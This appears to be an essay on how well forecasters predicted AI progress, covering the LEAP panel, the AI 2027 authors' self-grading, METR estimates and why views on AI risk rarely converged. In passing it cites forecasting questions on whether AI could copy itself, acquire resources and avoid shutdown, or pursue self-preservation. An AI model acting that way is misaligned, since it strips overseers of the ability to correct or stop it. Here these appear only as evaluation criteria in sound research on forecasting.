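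Both groups nevertheless expected AI to have a larger impact than they had in the summer of 2025. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

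AI had nearly reached one of their forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. They predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by then, as measured by METR. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The superforecasters were slightly more bullish than the experts this time, and they also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

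Many of the panel's questions will be harder to score than these. One was about whether a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress would best describe the world in 2030. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. The panelists themselves will decide the answer, so the experts were predicting what other panelists will think in 2030. That is not quite the same as predicting how capable AI will be, because the panelists may still disagree about it. According to a reader's comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers had to correct how they reported this kind of question.

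### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers for its errors to be measured. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, published its first results in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the real world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means that events kept pace, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. It averaged the scores by category and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

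The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The authors judged most of the story's descriptions accurate, including its prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

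If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the rapid improvement it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The story came out in April 2025, so the 21 months to January 2027 become about 32, and the 32 months to December 2027 become about 49. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow as well, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

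In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. They called the early 2026 section on automated coding "very on-point", but found more errors in the mid-2026 section. They had seen no sign of China's government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, as it does in the story. The leading American companies also had weaker security than the story's OpenBrain. The biggest error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

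The authors chose what to grade and how to combine the results, which is an obvious weakness. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The method they chose gave a lower score, so there is no sign that they were trying to make themselves look good. In August, however, they dropped the old predictions about computing power in late 2025 and benchmark scores in mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions.

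Another problem is that one of the most important quantities, how much AI speeds up AI research, is largely the authors' own estimate. After a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, the authors lowered the estimate for early 2025 that they had used in the story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story had the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over the year, and they now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Their method would show no progress, because 1.2 is where the story started, even though the speed-up grew by as much as they predicted.

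An outside assessment reached a similar result for the first few months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything the story predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. Because the predictions covered only five months, that delay means events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace.

### The reversal of November 2026

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the real world was ahead of *AI 2027* on what may be the scenario's most important measure, how much AI speeds up progress. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. They thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone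 had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

Their own forecasts also missed this. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

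The claim that events are ahead of the story depends heavily on METR's central estimate. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which by the story's formula makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. METR's range includes values both behind and ahead of the story. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company considered that evidence proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

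The writer Ramez Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the *AI 2027* chart overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. The chart has AI completing tasks that take months by this time.

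Some of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs. An expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster, but even a full tenfold correction would leave the chart more than ten times too high. However, Naam's figures don't rule out METR's estimate, because thousands of short tasks done quickly could still speed up research. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, AI's own contribution was smaller than the *AI 2027* group assumed.

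### Bets

Few bets between fast and slow AI forecasters have produced a clear result. Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad came closest. Alexander gave its deadline as "before 2025", and AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the winner depends on whether the original terms included the 2025 contest.

Other examples are offers rather than concluded bets. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. By AGI he meant a program that could prove theorems in proof-checking software as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as false. A commenter on *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

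The commenter acknowledged that such a bet makes no sense for people who are certain that AGI will soon bring disaster or abundance, because their winnings would be worthless. They could instead take the money now and repay more later if AGI didn't arrive, but that is effectively a loan, and a bank might offer better terms. The commenter replied that they should borrow from the bank until another loan no longer benefits them, and then take the bet as well. A fast forecaster may still have good reasons to refuse, so a lack of bets is weak evidence of how confident people are.

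### Effects outside AI companies

The scored forecasts support the fast side on capabilities. Superforecasters and experts repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and the people who expected the most progress were roughly right. The scores give less support to the timetable in *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures until at least the summer of 2026. But slow forecasters like Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what happens when AI is used outside the laboratory, and few of the scored forecasts were about that.

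Revenue is the most important exception, and even fast forecasters underestimated it. Customers were willing to pay for AI, but revenue doesn't measure how much more they produced with it. The AI Digest forecasters and *AI 2027* both predicted public concern too early, and *AI 2027* was also too early about China's government. In this small sample, fast forecasters were better at predicting the technology than at predicting how people and governments would respond.

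LEAP will provide better evidence in 2030. The median expert expects that by then Americans will use generative AI in 18% of their working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that self-driving cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. The self-driving forecast is the more useful test, because an hour can count as assisted even if AI has changed little about how the firm works. The drug forecast for 2040 depends on laboratories, clinical trials and regulators, but it covers only AI's share of drug revenue. If AI discovered half of all new drugs and the total number stayed the same, the fast forecasters would be right about the percentage, but medicine would not be advancing any faster.

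## Why participants' views rarely converged

In most of these exercises, participants' forecasts didn't end up closer together, even after weeks of discussion. The best-documented case is a 2023 adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, which concerns AI's dangers more than its speed. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

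Misunderstanding does not explain the lack of convergence well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group would have.

Misunderstanding better explains some of the published exchanges. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that after reading part of Alexander's critique several times, they still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him. In his argument about human forecasting, he assumed that biology limits what people can do, which they had denied in their essay.

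### Different starting probabilities

Two people can understand each other perfectly, agree about the evidence and still move further apart. Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they learn something new, is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

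Suppose both groups see a piece of evidence and agree that it is ten times more likely to appear if the danger from AI is real than if it is not. A forecast of 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.25. The evidence multiplies those odds by ten, to 2.5, which raises the forecast to about 71%. A forecast of 0.12% rises to about 1.2%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although everyone has updated correctly. The table shows the effect of more independent pieces of evidence, each equally strong.

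| Pieces of evidence | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

Reassuring evidence would close the gap much sooner. A single piece of evidence that was ten times more likely if the danger was not real than if it was would lower the forecasts to 2.4% and 0.012%. The most promising crux from 2023 was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap mainly by reassuring the worried group if nobody found such abilities.

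A very low forecast also limits how much its holder can expect to change it. To be consistent, someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can see at most a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics' small expected changes were therefore not a sign of stubbornness.

The two groups started with different probabilities partly because they made different comparisons. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived. One participant noticed that the sceptics also listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. With invented numbers, if extinction requires four failures and each has a 20% chance once the earlier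 ones have happened, the risk is 0.16%. If survival requires three successes and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 27%. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what happens by default, and a few more facts about current AI systems wouldn't show which assumption is right.

Discussion alone moved few participants because they started from different views and learned little from one another about what AI would do. The two sides also often disagreed about what the evidence meant. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how annual world economic growth of more than 15% at some point before 2070 would affect the risk from AI. Ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference, with disagreement within both groups. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others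 thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities (a common prior), revise them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current forecasts, those forecasts must be equal, even if the two have different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

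To prove this, suppose Maya's forecast is 20%, Tom's is 5%, and both forecasts are common knowledge. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Maya's private information could be any of several things consistent with M, but each must lead her to 20%, or her forecast would not be common knowledge. The probability given M alone is an average over these cases, so it is also 20%. The same reasoning about Tom gives 5%. But two people with a common prior must assign the same probability given M, so the two forecasts can't both be common knowledge.

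The common prior is the assumption that most clearly fails here. Without it, Maya and Tom can have different probabilities given M. The 2023 participants also didn't follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

The theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other reasons correctly. The two groups roughly knew each other's forecasts but largely distrusted the analysis behind them. One sceptic said that researchers on the worried side "seem to think very differently to me", and doubted that a change in those researchers' views would be a reason for the sceptic to change theirs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone who kept disagreeing was irrational.

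### Explaining contrary evidence as temporary

People can also keep a view by expecting contrary evidence to go away. Toner and colleagues concluded from the CSET workshop that fast forecasters can do this by blaming AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard on the software around it, and slow forecasters by saying that the research tasks AI has taken over are unusually easy to specify and grade. If no bottleneck has appeared yet, nobody can tell whether none exists or AI just hasn't reached it.

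Computer use has since improved a lot, and AI's OSWorld score at the end of 2025 beat the median forecast in AI Digest's survey. The fast forecaster's explanation implied that this would happen. But a slow forecaster can reply that OSWorld's tasks are themselves easy to specify and grade. Both explanations are reasonable, and the forecasters could make them testable by setting a deadline, for example by naming tasks that AI should still fail at in 2028. Without a deadline, they resemble the explanations that Kahneman and Treisman found within minutes for each other's experiments.

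The same record can also encourage both sides. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged. A fast forecaster can conclude that Kokotajlo is good at predicting AI's abilities, while a slow forecaster can conclude that even excellent predictions of those abilities are not enough to predict what AI will do to society.

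Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that each side was becoming more certain as data on AI's adoption came in. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is of little use until other people join, that Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription, and that two months is only long enough to count people who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity. ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Whether someone finds the chart impressive depends on whether they think adoption means trying a product or reorganising work.

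When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, and the two warned new readers that they might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities grow quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. This is consistent, but it means that new models, which fast forecasters watch most closely, can do little to change a slow forecaster's mind. Only evidence from workplaces could do that, and slow forecasters themselves expect it to take years to arrive.

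### Narrow questions and whole worldviews

Narayanan thinks part of the problem is that forecasters ask very narrow questions. He proposed to Cotra a comparison of whole worldviews, in which people would have to judge which worldview better fits many indicators taken together.

The 2023 results give him some support. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on the best 33. Six of these, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group. The best question, about METR's tests, would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

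Nobody asked the participants how they would react if several of these things happened together, and a combination could be much more informative. Suppose each of ten indicators is 1.5 times as likely to come out a certain way if the fast view is right as if it is wrong. One such result would raise a person's probability for the fast view from 10% to only 14%, but ten independent results would raise it to 87%. The indicators would probably not be independent, and neither were the AI results that surprised the 2022 tournament's forecasters. This is one reason Narayanan's method needs human judgement.

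When a question relies on human judgement, that judgement can become one more thing to disagree about, which is a reason to use strictly resolvable questions. One question in 2023 was whether someone would find a theoretical solution to making AI behave as people intend, as judged by experts whom the worried group would choose. The median worried participant said a solution would reduce their forecast from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic said theirs would not change. Another question was about published demonstrations of AI pursuing goals such as self-preservation. One participant called their forecast on that question "essentially meaningless" because the answer depended so much on what counted and who was judging. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that questions without objective criteria are less useful when people associated with one side decide the answer.

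The two approaches could be combined if both sides agreed on the indicators, and how much each should count, before seeing the data. Toner and colleagues suggest several that AI companies could report:

- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed
- whether companies lay off junior engineers while hiring research scientists
- how long companies use their best models internally before releasing them
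- whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do

The last of these would test the expanding-pie picture directly. Hiring would be a less useful indicator if AI improved very quickly, because companies might stop relying on their human researchers before changing whom they employed.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can find a middle position between *AI 2027* and their own view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a worldview as a tightly connected set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence and perhaps values, so anyone who combines parts of two worldviews risks contradicting themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale".

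This seems too strong. In the same guide, they say that someone can consistently accept their argument that the economy will adopt AI slowly without accepting their argument that people can keep AI under control. People can also make an intermediate forecast without mixing the two theories. They can give the fast view a 30% chance and the slow view 70%, just as a meteorologist can give rain a 30% chance without predicting light rain.

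### Peers, recruitment and public positions

Each group in the 2023 collaboration said it would learn most from seeing its own peers change their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or higher. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if that happened and at 0.02% if it didn't. For the worried group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say they had halved their own estimates. The median worried participant would put the risk at 6% if they did and at about 32% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said it would not affect their forecasts.

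These answers could suggest loyalty to a group, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw their peers as a source of information. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something important. The collaboration couldn't separate the two explanations. An experiment might do so by showing everyone the same new evidence and telling only half that their peers had changed their minds. If the people who were told moved much further, that would suggest deference to the group, although they might also think their peers had understood the evidence better.

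Recruitment made convergence less likely. The organisers chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and worried participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. This left out people with intermediate views. The sceptics had also kept their low forecasts throughout a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, so they had already heard some of the other side's arguments and not found them convincing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how newcomers would react.

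Defending a view in public may also make it harder to change, but this can't be the main reason views rarely converged. Most of the 2023 participants barely moved, even though the published report identifies them only by pseudonyms, while the *AI 2027* group has publicly changed its dates several times. Narayanan and Kapoor have made a more lasting public commitment, renaming their newsletter after their essay and turning the essay into a book. Neither side has given up its theory, which would be harder than changing a date.

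Personal hostility doesn't explain much either. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 worried participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group.

### When forecasts did change

Forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI can do in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models from mid-2025. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

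Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecasts were 27% with language models and 12% without. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the forecasts spanned a noticeably narrower range. Because the forecasters saw the results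 and the other forecasts together, it is unclear which narrowed the range. They were also not grouped by whether they expected fast or slow AI progress, so the result may not apply to that dispute.

All three groups did agree, however, that the outbreak risk would be higher if language models helped novices more in the experiment. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. Everyone therefore considered the experiment's result relevant. By contrast, the participants of 2023 couldn't agree whether high economic growth would be a good sign or a bad one.

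In the 2023 collaboration, too, the news seems to have changed more minds than the debate did. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4 came out, and one of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Only one mentioned a reason they might have learned from an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, some raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

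Later revisions to the *AI 2027* group's timelines also followed events, including METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Cotra shortened hers after AI improved at programming faster than she had expected. In all these cases, something people already thought mattered turned out differently than they had expected. Debates rarely surprise participants who already know each other's arguments. Conditional forecasts can partly make up for this by having people imagine the surprise. METR's pilot, for example, had forecasters assume that AI could beat researchers at month-long projects.

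### Whether convergence is the right goal

Convergence is a poor measure of success. People who reason correctly can move apart, and someone who sees everyone else's forecasts may shift towards the average without learning anything about the subject. Such shifts could account for some of the narrowing that Parry and colleagues observed.

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures of a question's usefulness. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, and it is negative if the disagreement is expected to grow. The question about economic growth above 15% was the most informative one for the worried group, but it was also among those expected to increase disagreement the most. An organiser who wanted only convergence would have dropped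 it and missed a real dispute about whether very fast growth would be reassuring.

How far apart people seem also depends on the question. The same two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. They differed much more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Those dates are more useful for studying the dispute over speed than a small change in either group's estimate of extinction risk.

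A better test of an exercise is whether participants change their minds in the way they said they would. In the 2023 collaboration, worried participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but a few then lowered their forecasts substantially when policymakers began to take AI risk more seriously. Organisers can only discover such mismatches by going back to the same people after the events, which LEAP is designed to do.
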